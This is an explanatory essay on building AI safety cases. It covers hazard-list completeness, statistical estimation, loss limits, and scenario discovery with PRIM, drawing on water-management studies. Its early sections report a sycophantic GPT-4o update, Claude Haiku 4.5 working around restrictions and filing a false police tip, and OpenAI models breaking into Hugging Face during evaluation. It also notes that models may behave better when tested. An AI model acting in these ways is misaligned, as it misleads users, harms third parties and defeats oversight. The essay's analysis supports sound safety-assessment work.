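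In newer ratings from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, a panel of seven experts gave the safety frameworks of Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. The other five companies received a D or lower. Risk identification is one of four indicators behind each grade and isn't graded separately, so the grades don't show how well each company identifies risks. Several frameworks have changed since the 2025 ratings. Anthropic has replaced the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, and Meta's new framework gives more detail on how it identifies risks. A reviewer should therefore read the current framework and ask the developer for records of any searches, including searches that found nothing.

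### Two hazards that arrived without a test

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway. It had no specific test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for its models already included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

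The second case happened partly during testing. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

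A pre-release test is a poor defence against a hazard that can occur during the test. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, also in July, did so during an evaluation too. In April, while reviewing a different company, Barrett and colleagues had listed a badly isolated sandbox as one route to severe harm. So in both cases, somebody had already described the general hazard. A developer could probably fill some of the gaps in its list with little effort by comparing it with lists from other teams and companies.

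### Comparing two lists

Comparing lists can also show roughly how much both have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Two teams can apply this method, called capture-recapture, to hazards if they search separately.

Suppose one team lists 40 hazards and another lists 30, with 20 in common. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, which suggests that it finds about half of all hazards. If its 30 hazards are half of the total, there are 60:

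40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

The two lists together contain 50 different hazards, so about ten are on neither.

The calculation assumes that the teams' findings are independent. In practice, both teams will have read the same papers and will tend to find the same obvious hazards. Suppose there are 100 hazards, 50 obvious and 50 obscure. Each team has a 70% chance of finding any obvious hazard and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each team lists 40 hazards, and 25 appear on both lists. The formula gives a total of 64. Since the teams have found 55 between them, this implies that nine are missing, when in fact 45 are.

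In the DeepMind review, Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters in the argument and mark ten as ones DeepMind had already noted. If those ten were DeepMind's whole list, the formula would give 10 × 20 ÷ 10 = 20, implying that nothing was missing. That estimate is meaningless because the reviewers had read DeepMind's list before writing theirs. To get a useful estimate, the teams must work separately and submit their lists before they talk to each other.

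Somebody also has to decide when two entries describe the same hazard. In the first example, a strict judge might find only 15 matches, which raises the estimate of missing hazards from ten to 25. A lenient judge might find 25 matches, which lowers the estimate to three. The teams should agree on a rule for matching before either sees the other's list, or the developer will be tempted to choose the rule that gives the lower estimate.

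Even a careful estimate applies only to the system that the teams examined. If the developer later gives the model a web browser, it will have hazards that neither team could have listed. Attackers look for weaknesses that the defenders have overlooked, so even a small number of missing hazards can be serious. If the matching rule is fair, it is best to treat the estimate as a minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to keep searching, but a low one is only weak evidence that the list is nearly complete.

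### Counting the types seen only once

After release, a developer can also use past incidents to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new type. This method, called Good-Turing estimation, needs only the number of incidents and the number of types that have appeared exactly once. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it during wartime codebreaking.

Suppose a developer has recorded 400 incidents, and 12 types appear only once. If the developer compares each incident with the other 399, 12 of the 400 will be of a type that the others don't include. This suggests that about 3% of future incidents will be of a type not yet in the record. The chance that at least one of the next ten will be of a new type is then about 26%.

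A developer can repeat this estimate every week, and a steady fall would be some evidence that its list is covering more of what happens in use. But the estimate depends heavily on how analysts categorize incidents. If an analyst files the 12 unusual incidents under "other misuse", no type appears only once and the estimate falls to zero. A reviewer should look at the incidents themselves, especially any in a broad category.

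The record also includes only the incidents that somebody noticed. Monitoring systems are usually designed around known hazards, so they are most likely to miss the new types that the method is meant to count. The false police tip took about two months to detect and report, so a count made in the meantime could easily have left it out.

The 3% estimate holds only if future incidents resemble past ones. A new model breaks this assumption, so its incidents need a separate count. Attackers break it too, because they have more reason to invent new methods once a developer blocks the known ones, so the share of new types may rise as safeguards against listed types improve. New types could also account for more than 3% of the harm, since one new type of incident could do more damage than the other 400 together.

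### When nothing has happened yet

The most severe events may never have happened, but the rule of three still gives an upper limit on how common such an event could be. If an event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which is the upper limit at 95% confidence.

If a developer runs 3,000 test sessions without a harmful event, the rate is probably below one in 1,000. At a million sessions a day, that rate could still mean up to 1,000 harmful events a day. To show that there would be no more than one a day, the developer would need three million test sessions without a harmful event. Barrett and colleagues say that systems capable of severe harm usually have to meet a failure probability of around one in a billion, which by the same rule would take three billion trials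 without a failure. They argue that no known method can establish such a low probability by testing a system only from the outside.

The trials must also be different enough to count separately. DeepMind's safety case used 11 tasks to test situational awareness, but in nine of them the model had to realise that it could not finish its work without changing a configuration file. The reviewers concluded that there were really about three distinct tests. If a model failed 11 independent tasks, its chance of succeeding at another task of the same kind would be below about 24%, with 95% confidence. If it failed only three, the limit would be 63%. (For such small numbers these figures come from the exact formula, because 3/*n* is too rough.)

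A large number of trials can be weaker evidence than it seems if the trials share blind spots. Three million sessions based on the same hazard list may never include the situation that causes harm, and graders may not recognise an unfamiliar kind of harm. Trials run before a model update no longer count in full, because they tested a different system. Attackers also don't choose their inputs at random. Once one finds an input that works, others can repeat it thousands of times, so a failure that is extremely rare in testing can become common in use. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

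### Unknown scenarios in self-driving cars

The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses a similar problem in self-driving cars. It covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, for example when a camera works as designed but low sunlight hides a pedestrian. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The developer tries to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover the unknown ones through varied testing and extended driving, until the remaining risk from both groups is acceptable. An AI safety case could borrow this approach by setting a limit on the risk from unlisted hazards and separately reporting the evidence that the limit is met.

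The rule of three is also of limited use to car makers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. At the American death rate at the time, about 1.09 per 100 million miles, the distance was 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years, and any major change to the software could mean starting again.

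Self-driving cars are an easier case in one way, because a company can restrict them to certain streets, speeds and weather. This removes many unknown scenarios before testing starts. The developer of a general-purpose model can restrict its tools and users, but those users can still ask it for almost anything.

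## Stating a safety claim about outcomes instead of threats

RAND's calculation for self-driving cars used deaths per mile, whatever caused the crashes. Someone writing an AI safety case can make the same kind of claim. They may not know how the model will fail, but they can state how much harm, and to whom, would be too much. Scenario discovery, info-gap analysis and dynamic adaptive pathways all need such a statement, because each tests a plan against a limit on a measurable outcome.

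### Two claims about one model

The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues claims that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests a more exact alternative, in which the developer claims that the probability of cyber misuse causing more than a stated number of dollars or deaths is below a stated percentage. A reviewer can check figures like these, but the claim still names a threat. Here is how a threat-worded and an outcome-worded claim might read for the same invented model:

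- Releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
- For 90 days after release, no single failure of this version of the model will cost people outside the company more than $1 million in total. The claim covers use through the developer's own website, at up to 100,000 sessions a day. It lapses if the developer changes the model, gives it new tools or exceeds that traffic.

Suppose the model starts paying some users' bills twice. There is no attacker, so the first claim remains true however much money the users lose. Under the second claim, every dollar they lose counts towards the limit, even though nobody foresaw this failure.

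The second claim is much harder to support because it needs evidence about how large failures of any kind could become before someone stops them, whereas cyber tests are at least relevant to the first. Engineers also can't tell from the second claim what to test, so the developer still needs a hazard list for finding and fixing problems.

Nobody can be certain that every failure will stay within the limit. The claim can include a probability, as Buhl and colleagues do with their limit of one in ten million per year, or it can use info-gap analysis, which needs no probability. In either case, confidence in the argument is separate from the claim itself. *Assessing confidence* compares it to how often a weather forecaster's predictions of sun turn out to be right, as distinct from the prediction itself.

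### What the claim has to specify

A safety claim about outcomes needs a rule for which harms count as caused by the model. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) start from the legal test of whether the harm would have happened without the model. That test alone would include a huge number of marginal contributions, so they suggest that a limit could cover only direct effects. These would include harm to users and harm by malicious actors, but not the losses of workers whose jobs AI replaces. For harms that already exist, such as fraud, they usually prefer to count only the increase, which means the developer has to state a baseline. If the baseline includes the expected harm from competitors' models, each company can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own.

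A safety claim about outcomes must specify whose losses it counts. All six losses in Mylius's analysis fell on the AI company, but a safety case for a public release has to count everyone else's. American nuclear regulators consider people within one mile of a plant for one limit and within 50 miles for another. An AI service has no such boundary, because its users and their victims can be anywhere.

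A safety claim should define the deployment and the model it covers. DeepMind's scheming case covers "internal deployment". In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether this meant the laboratory or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. They also could not tell whether the "model" included its tools, memory and scaffolding. A claim should also state whether it covers testing, since the Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation.

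A safety claim about outcomes needs a time period. Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues think 12 months might suit AI companies, but point out that building a biological weapon can take several years. It is therefore better to state two periods: how long the developer may run the model under the safety case, and how long afterwards any resulting harm still counts.

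Buhl and colleagues recommend naming in advance the events that would require an update to the safety case, such as a new jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) or a large improvement in the model after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, commits the company to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk may no longer hold. DeepMind's safety case was meant to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but Barrett and colleagues object that it had no measurable criterion for when it stopped applying. Such a criterion matters because developers are deliberately improving abilities, such as planning and situational awareness, that would make an inability argument false.

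### The planners' checklist

RAND analysts organise this information with a checklist called XLRM. The letters stand for uncertain factors (X), actions or "levers" (L), relationships (R) and measures of outcome (M). In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, RAND used it to ask which near-term policies would support both economic growth and a healthy environment through the twenty-first century. The table's last column fills in the checklist for an AI deployment.

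| Part | RAND's study | AI deployment |
|---|---|---|
| X: factors outside the planner's control | Economic growth, population, resilience of the environment | Share of sessions that a failure affects, cost in each, time to notice it, time to stop it |
| L: actions to choose among | A pollution tax, with near-term emissions targets added later | Staged release, or wide release with automatic detection |
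| R: how actions and factors produce outcomes | A simulation called Wonderland | A formula for the total loss |
| M: how to judge an outcome | Income per person, length of life, environmental quality | Dollars lost, compared with the loss limit |

Some items, such as a detector, belong partly in two rows. A developer can buy a faster detector but can't choose how well it will work on an unfamiliar failure.

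XLRM has its own list, which can also be incomplete. RAND added "potential surprises" under every heading of its uncertain factors. But the factors in the last column describe a failure's size and duration, not its cause. A software bug, a stolen account and a scheming model could all affect some share of sessions and do some amount of harm. A hazard that nobody has thought of doesn't need its own entry, provided its harm works through these factors and appears in the measure. That condition is a new completeness claim, and a reviewer should mark it like any other.

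The relationships can be fairly simple. RAND's team rejected several more detailed simulations because they could not produce a wide enough range of futures and would have been hard to modify. The checklist is only a first draft. According to RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, analysts return to this step whenever the simulations reveal a weakness that a new action might address.

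### What counts as severe harm

DeepMind's reviewers based their working definition of severe harm on New York's AI law and a scale used by Britain's National Protective Security Authority. On that scale, "severe" means 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds in economic damage.

OpenAI has two definitions. Its *Preparedness Framework*, revised in 2025, sets a very high threshold so that the worst risks get the most attention. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower one because the company wrote it to meet legal requirements, though OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach. The legal definition in the table comes from the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

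| Definition | Harm to people | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's reviewers | 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | Above $1 billion |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |

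New York's original threshold was 100 people, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. California and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

The New York definition still contains a list of hazards. An incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. If an AI model wrote a faulty update like CrowdStrike's and a careless engineer approved it, the definition would probably exclude the resulting losses, however large. A developer that copied this definition into its top claim would again limit the claim to listed hazards.

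These definitions also aren't loss limits, because they set how severe an event must be to qualify but not how likely it is allowed to be. New York's law refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" without giving a probability. The definitions don't make smaller losses acceptable either. A $900 million failure would fall below all four financial thresholds, but few people would want a developer to tolerate it.

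### Who sets the loss limit

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set risk limits. *Lessons from External Review* quotes DeepMind as saying that society should decide whether a harm is severe. The reviewers reply that, until society agrees, the developer must at least state the scale of harm its safety case covers. In a survey cited by *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk.

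None of the proposals from American politicians and companies would settle the limit for a particular release. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Anthropic has proposed a bill that would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damages are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. For now, a developer will usually have to propose a limit and let outside reviewers challenge it.

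Copying a limit from another industry is common, but existing limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable chance of an event that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million per year, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion per year, a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. A developer could find a precedent for almost any limit between these two.

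A claim about an AI model's outcomes covers more than a cyber claim does, so using the same limit for both would make the outcome claim stricter. American regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch, which were debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same in total.

Whoever chooses the limit should do so before seeing the analysis. Otherwise, a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to judge the estimated loss acceptable. Once the limit is fixed, the company has an incentive to lower the estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among separate assessors who each judge only one part. In the example below, different people could estimate the loss from a failure and the time needed to notice it.

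They also advise against letting a risk limit alone decide a release, because risk estimates for AI are so unreliable. They would rely mainly on capability thresholds, which developers can test more easily. This is a strong objection to any claim that depends on one accurate estimate of loss, but a weaker one if the developer shows that the plan would stay within the limit even if the estimate were badly wrong. Capability thresholds, however, cover only the capabilities that somebody thought to list.

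### Harms that do not fit one number

RAND's study used four measures because people disagree about what a good future is. One counted only income and length of life in rich countries, while another covered the whole world and included the environment. A safety case could similarly set separate limits on deaths, injuries and financial losses, and require the plan to meet them all. Converting all three into dollars would mean putting a price on a life, and readers might not notice where the author had done so.

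Even a total in dollars doesn't show how many people share a loss or how easily they can bear it. A loss of $1 million could mean $20 each for 50,000 people or $100,000 each for ten. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* points out that damage a rich country could afford might be catastrophic elsewhere. Some industries deal with this by setting stricter limits for vulnerable people, as American oil and gas facilities must for schools, hospitals and prisons.

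Other harms, such as discrimination, disinformation and social disruption, have no settled measure. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with deaths and other harms that are easier to count, while working on measures for the rest. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of the four risk categories in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but says its approach to the fourth, harmful manipulation, is still at an early stage. If a developer can't yet measure a harm, the top claim should explicitly exclude it, so that nobody mistakes a limit on financial loss for a limit on all harm.

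### A worked example

The following example is deliberately small, and all of its figures are invented. A developer is choosing between a staged release and a wide release of the same model. It assumes that some failure will occur, without saying what kind. The failure affects a share *g* of the *N* sessions each day and costs *v* dollars in each affected session. The developer takes *D* days to notice it and another *R* days to stop it. The total loss is:

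Loss = *N* × *g* × *v* × (*D* + *R*)

The developer's best estimates are that the failure affects one session in 1,000 (*g* = 0.001) and costs $20 each time (*v* = 20). The loss limit is $1 million for a single failure.

| | Staged release | Wide release with automatic detection |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions a day (*N*) | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Days to notice (*D*) | 2 | 0.1 |
| Days to stop (*R*) | 1 | 0.1 |
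| Loss per day | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Total loss | $6,000 | $4,000 |

Both options are far below the limit. The wide release has ten times the traffic but is slightly further below the limit, because the developer expects to stop a failure 15 times as quickly. The limit applies to each failure separately, so a developer that expects many failures would also need a limit for the whole period.

The formula leaves out three kinds of harm:

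- **Instant or irreversible harm.** The formula makes the loss proportional to the delay, so a fast enough response always reduces it almost to zero. But Knight Capital's losses took only 45 minutes, so a detector that took 0.1 days, or about two and a half hours, would have been too late. No response can reverse a death.
- **Harm that continues after shutdown.** The formula stops counting when the developer stops the failure. A user who has obtained instructions for a weapon still has them, and faulty code that the model wrote may keep running in other companies' software.
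- **Failures that grow.** The formula assumes that the share of affected sessions stays the same. If attackers share a successful method and the share doubles every day, a failure in the staged release would cost more than $1 million by the end of the ninth day. At a constant rate, it would cost $18,000.

A developer could represent growth by letting *g* change over time, and continuing harm by adding a term for harm after shutdown. Instant harm needs a different kind of protection, such as a cap on how much money the model can move in one session or a rule that a person must approve any action that can't be undone.

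## Scenario discovery: searching for the conditions under which safeguards fail

By the developer's best estimates, a failure in the staged release costs $6,000, far below the $1 million limit. But any of those estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, and several could be wrong at once. Scenario discovery shows which combinations of errors would push the loss over the limit.

### The procedure

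An analyst first chooses the uncertain factors and gives each one a range. The ranges should include values that most people consider unlikely, because the aim is to find out what makes the plan fail.

Each future is a set of values, one for each factor. Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten factors with three values each already make 59,049 futures. Many analysts instead use a Latin hypercube sample, which divides each factor's range into as many slices as there are futures to run and uses each slice once, so even 200 futures cover the whole range of every factor. The number of futures can be anything from a few hundred to several million, according to *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020).

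The analyst then simulates the plan in each future. Some of the outcome depends on chance, such as which users run into a bug on its first day. Bartholomew and Kwakkel describe the usual approach, which is to run each future several times with different random draws and summarise the results. A safety case should probably use a high percentile as its summary, because an average can hide a few very large losses.

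Next, the analyst marks every future in which the plan breaks its limit. An algorithm then searches for a "box", a set of ranges for a few factors that contains many failures and few successes. For an AI service, a box might be "at least 1% of sessions affected, and at least five days before anyone notices".

*A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) presented scenario discovery as a better way to choose scenarios. A planner who writes a handful of stories about the future and tests a plan against them learns only how the plan performs in those stories, much as a developer who tests against a hazard list learns only about the listed hazards. In scenario discovery, the analyst runs the simulation first, then writes the stories to describe the failures it produced.

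### A water plan in southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing region east of Los Angeles. Its 2005 plan was to use 75% more groundwater and over six times as much recycled wastewater by 2025. The agency was confident that the plan would work in the climate of the past, but had not considered climate change.

RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how researchers tested the plan by simulating the region's water supply up to 2040, using weather sequences based on 21 climate models. Based on the models, winter precipitation could rise by about 10% but was more likely to fall, by up to 20%. MEDIATION's *Robust Decision Making*, a summary of the study, lists six areas of uncertainty: the climate, demand for water, the effect of climate change on imported water, the response of the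 groundwater basin, the agency's success in carrying out its own projects, and future costs.

The researchers counted the plan as failing in a future if supplying water and covering any shortages cost more than $3.75 billion over 35 years, 20% above the cost the agency expected if all its assumptions held. They ran 200 futures in which precipitation declined, and the plan failed in nearly 120. The 200 excluded the wetter futures, in which the plan performed well, so this result doesn't mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing.

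High costs were likely only when three conditions held together:

- Precipitation fell by a large amount.
- Climate change had a large effect on imported water.
- Less rain seeped into the local groundwater basin.

The agency now had something specific to protect itself against. It could expand a programme that stored water for dry years, which would help in a temporary drought but not if precipitation declined permanently. Capturing storm water and putting more recycled water into the ground would help in most climates.

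RAND tested eight modified plans. One kept the agency's original plan but added efficiency measures and storm-water capture if reserves fell below a set level, which cut the failures from about 120 to 30. Doing everything immediately removed almost all the failures, but it might have taken a great deal of staff time and political effort. According to MEDIATION, a promising compromise was to expand groundwater storage and recycling early and add the other measures if monitoring showed shortages coming. This removed more than 80% of the high-cost outcomes.

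The agency took part in four workshops. *Preparing for an Uncertain Future Climate in the Inland Empire*, by Knopman, Lempert and colleagues, covers the last one. The agency then used the results to explain its existing plan to partner agencies and to argue for more aggressive action. However, the RAND brief doesn't report how many of the 120 failures met all three conditions, which a reviewer would need to know before relying on them.

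Other Californian agencies have since used the method. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* reduced hundreds of simulations to three scenarios that would require major changes or investment. In *Identifying and Planning for Vulnerabilities*, Miro (2022) tested supply and demand for a water district in the San Bernardino Valley across 1,872 futures and identified signs that demand might be about to exceed supply.

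### The Colorado River

One of the largest applications is on the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people in the American Southwest. In 2010, the US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the river began studying whether it could meet their needs over the next 50 years. They combined many possible sequences of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for how the reservoirs would operate, then simulated the river and its 12 reservoirs month by month in each of the 23,508 resulting futures.

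One of the study's main objectives was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, more than 1,000 feet above sea level. The analysts found that the lower part of the basin was vulnerable when two conditions held together. The river's long-term average flow had to fall below 15 million acre-feet a year, and there had to be an eight-year drought in which the average was below 13 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.)

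The historical record already contained such conditions, so nobody could dismiss the scenario as a product of the climate models. The upper part of the basin was instead vulnerable to a steady decline in supply that appeared only in the projections.

The states and the Bureau then put together four portfolios of measures, including desalination, wastewater reuse and farm conservation. One portfolio contained only the measures shared by two competing plans, one focused on reliability and the other on the environment. The basin's managers have since gone ahead with measures that looked worthwhile in most futures. But in many futures, none of the four portfolios was enough. Follow-up work by Bloom in 2015 suggested that if a severe decline in supply was about 30% likely, the region would probably need more drastic changes, such as new ways of pricing and trading water.

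The 2007 federal rules for operating Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the other main reservoir, expire at the end of 2026. The Bureau has again tested candidate replacements over a wide range of futures and looked for the conditions in which each performs badly.

### How the algorithm finds a box

Most analysts search for boxes with the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. Benjamin Bryant and Lempert adapted it for scenario discovery in 2010. Free software now runs PRIM, and EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* shows how to apply it to Bryant and Lempert's original data, which has nine uncertain factors.

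PRIM works by repeatedly trimming the edges of a box:

1. Start with a box that contains every future.
2. For each factor, try cutting off a thin slice with the lowest values, then one with the highest. A slice typically holds about 5% of the futures in the box.
3. Make the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box.
4. Repeat until the box holds too few futures to be useful.
5. Try moving each side of the final box outwards again, in case an earlier cut went too far.
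6. To look for a second box, remove the futures in the first and start again with the rest.

The method is "patient" because each cut is small. After ten cuts of 5%, about 60% of the futures remain, so a poor early cut does limited damage. The main alternative, a decision tree, splits the data into larger pieces. If each split halved the data, less than 0.1% would be left after ten splits.

Every cut produces another possible box, and the analyst chooses among them using two measures:

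Coverage = failures in the box ÷ all failures

Density = failures in the box ÷ all futures in the box

Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside a box, and density is the share of futures inside the box that are failures. Raising one usually lowers the other. A box containing every future has 100% coverage but may have a low density, while a box around a single failure has 100% density but almost no coverage. The course slides *Scenario discovery* add a third goal, interpretability, and call it highly subjective. In practice, an interpretable box usually has few conditions. A box with eight conditions may fit the simulation well, but a board member is unlikely to remember them.

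### Twenty-seven futures for the staged release

The staged release has 100,000 sessions a day. Suppose that stopping a failure always takes one day after someone notices it, and that the other three factors can each take three values:

- The share of sessions affected (*g*) is 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1.
- The cost in each affected session (*v*) is $2, $20 or $200.
- The time to notice (*D*) is 1, 5 or 20 days.

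This gives 27 futures. The table groups them by daily loss, since different combinations of *g* and *v* can produce the same loss.

| Loss per day | Combinations of *g* and *v* | Total if *D* = 1 | Total if *D* = 5 | Total if *D* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1 | $400 | $1,200 | $4,200 |
| $2,000 | 2 | $4,000 | $12,000 | $42,000 |
| $20,000 | 3 | $40,000 | $120,000 | $420,000 |
| $200,000 | 2 | $400,000 | $1.2 million | $4.2 million |
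| $2 million | 1 | $4 million | $12 million | $42 million |

Seven futures exceed $1 million. Four are in the fourth row, which represents two combinations, and three are in the last row. The next table shows some boxes an analyst could draw around them.

| Conditions | Futures | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 7 | 100% | 26% |
| *g* at least 0.01 | 18 | 7 | 100% | 39% |
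| *g* at least 0.01, *v* at least $20 | 12 | 7 | 100% | 58% |
| *g* at least 0.01, *v* at least $20, *D* at least 5 | 8 | 6 | 86% | 75% |
| *g* at least 0.01, *v* = $200 | 6 | 5 | 71% | 83% |
| *g* at least 0.01, *v* = $200, *D* at least 5 | 4 | 4 | 57% | 100% |

With only three values per factor, each cut removes a large part of the box, so this is a crude version of PRIM. The first two cuts lose no failures. For the next cut, PRIM's basic rule selects the box with *v* = $200, because its density is higher. An analyst who cares more about coverage would instead keep *v* at $20 or more and add the condition on *D*, which captures six failures rather than five. This box misses only one failure, which affects 10% of sessions at $200 each and costs $4 million even though someone notices it within a day.

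We can test the wide release against the same futures. It looked slightly safer at the best estimates because of its automatic detector. If the detector misses the failure, and people notice and stop it no faster than in the staged release, the wide release exceeds the limit in 15 of the 27 futures.

### From a box to a deployment restriction

For a safety claim, the developer should start with a box that has 100% coverage, since any failure outside the box contradicts the claim. The box with two conditions qualifies. It supports this statement:

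In the futures tested, a failure of the staged release costs more than $1 million only if it affects at least 1% of sessions and costs at least $20 per affected session.

The developer tested nothing between $2 and $20, so the results don't show that every cost below $20 is safe. A failure that costs $10 in 10% of sessions and goes unnoticed for 20 days costs $2.1 million in total. A reviewer should check for gaps like this wherever a box's edge falls between two tested values.

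The developer could prevent all seven failures by capping the cost of a session at $2. The worst loss would then be $420,000. No untested values below the highest ones tested could produce a larger loss, because raising a factor in this formula never lowers the loss. But a model that can spend no more than $2 per session may be of little use.

A $20 cap removes five of the seven failures. The two that remain both affect 10% of sessions for at least five days before anyone notices. If the developer can also notice every failure within one day, the worst loss is $400,000. The safety claim could then read:

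No single failure that affects up to 10% of sessions will cost more than $1 million, as long as the model can cost people no more than $20 in any session and the developer notices every failure within one day and stops it within one more day.

Each condition needs its own evidence. Software outside the model could enforce a limit on payments, and a reviewer could test that software directly. However, the limit doesn't cover every loss a session might cause. If the model gives bad tax advice, a user could lose thousands of dollars without the model spending anything. The developer would have to prevent such uses or exclude them from the claim. To measure how long its staff take to notice failures, the developer could plant harmless ones without warning and record when staff find them.

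Reducing traffic would be much less efficient. With no other restriction, the developer would have to cut the staged release from 100,000 sessions a day to 2,380 to keep all 27 futures within the limit.

Low density is less of a problem for the safety claim than low coverage, but a rule that forbids a low-density box also forbids some safe operation. In the two-condition box, five of the 12 futures are harmless. A developer might accept this if the restriction is minor, but look for a denser box before adopting a burdensome one.

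### A loss outside the simulation

Suppose the model can cause an immediate, irreversible loss of $2 million in a way nobody has considered, such as by deleting a customer's only copy of some records. This loss would exceed the limit in all 27 futures, but the simulation would still count 20 of them as safe. The formula has no term for instant harm, so neither choosing a different box nor adding more runs can reveal the loss.

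If the analyst adds a factor for immediate loss, with values of zero and $2 million, the analysis has 54 futures, of which 34 fail. PRIM would then find the problem with its first cut, because every future with the immediate loss fails. Thinking of the factor is the difficult part. It doesn't have to name a cause, though, so "an immediate loss of any kind" is easier to think of than the deletion of a particular customer's records. The analyst can routinely ask whether harm could arrive all at once, continue after shutdown or spread.

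### Ranges, correlations and unstable boxes

The results also depend on the ranges, which are often little more than guesses. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the false police tip, three times the longest delay in the example. A failure that affects 1% of sessions and costs $20 per affected session causes a loss of $420,000 if the delay is 20 days, which is below the limit, but $1.22 million if the delay is 60 days.

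The results also depend on the upper limit set for *g*. A faulty update could affect every session, and the loss could then reach $4 million even with the $20 cap and one-day detection. If the analyst adds *g* = 1 to the original example, there are 15 failures in 36 futures, and the coverage of the box with three conditions drops from 86% to 67%, although neither the model nor the plan has changed. The safety claim above therefore covers only failures that affect up to 10% of sessions. The developer could enforce that limit for new faults by giving each update to a tenth of its users for the first few days, but this would not stop an attack that someone discovers a month later and uses everywhere.

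A reviewer should ask where each range came from and how the results change if the range doubles. Nobody should read the share of futures in which safeguards fail as a probability, because adding a few harmless values to any range would lower that share.

Correlated factors are another problem, because the example treats all 27 combinations alike. People would probably notice a failure in 10% of sessions sooner than one in 0.1%. If the analyst decides that a failure affecting 10% of sessions could never go unnoticed for 20 days, three futures are removed, two of which are failures. The box with three conditions then has 80% coverage and 67% density. Correlation can also make high values of *v* and *D* occur together more often than an even sample suggests, because a skilled attacker may cause more damage per session and hide it for longer.

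Some versions of PRIM handle correlated factors by rotating them before drawing the box. This can improve coverage and density, but the resulting conditions apply to mixtures of factors and can be hard to explain. Other versions rotate only groups of similar factors, which keeps the conditions easier to read. Slanted boundaries do not always help, and one decision-tree method that uses them did no better than PRIM in a recent comparison.

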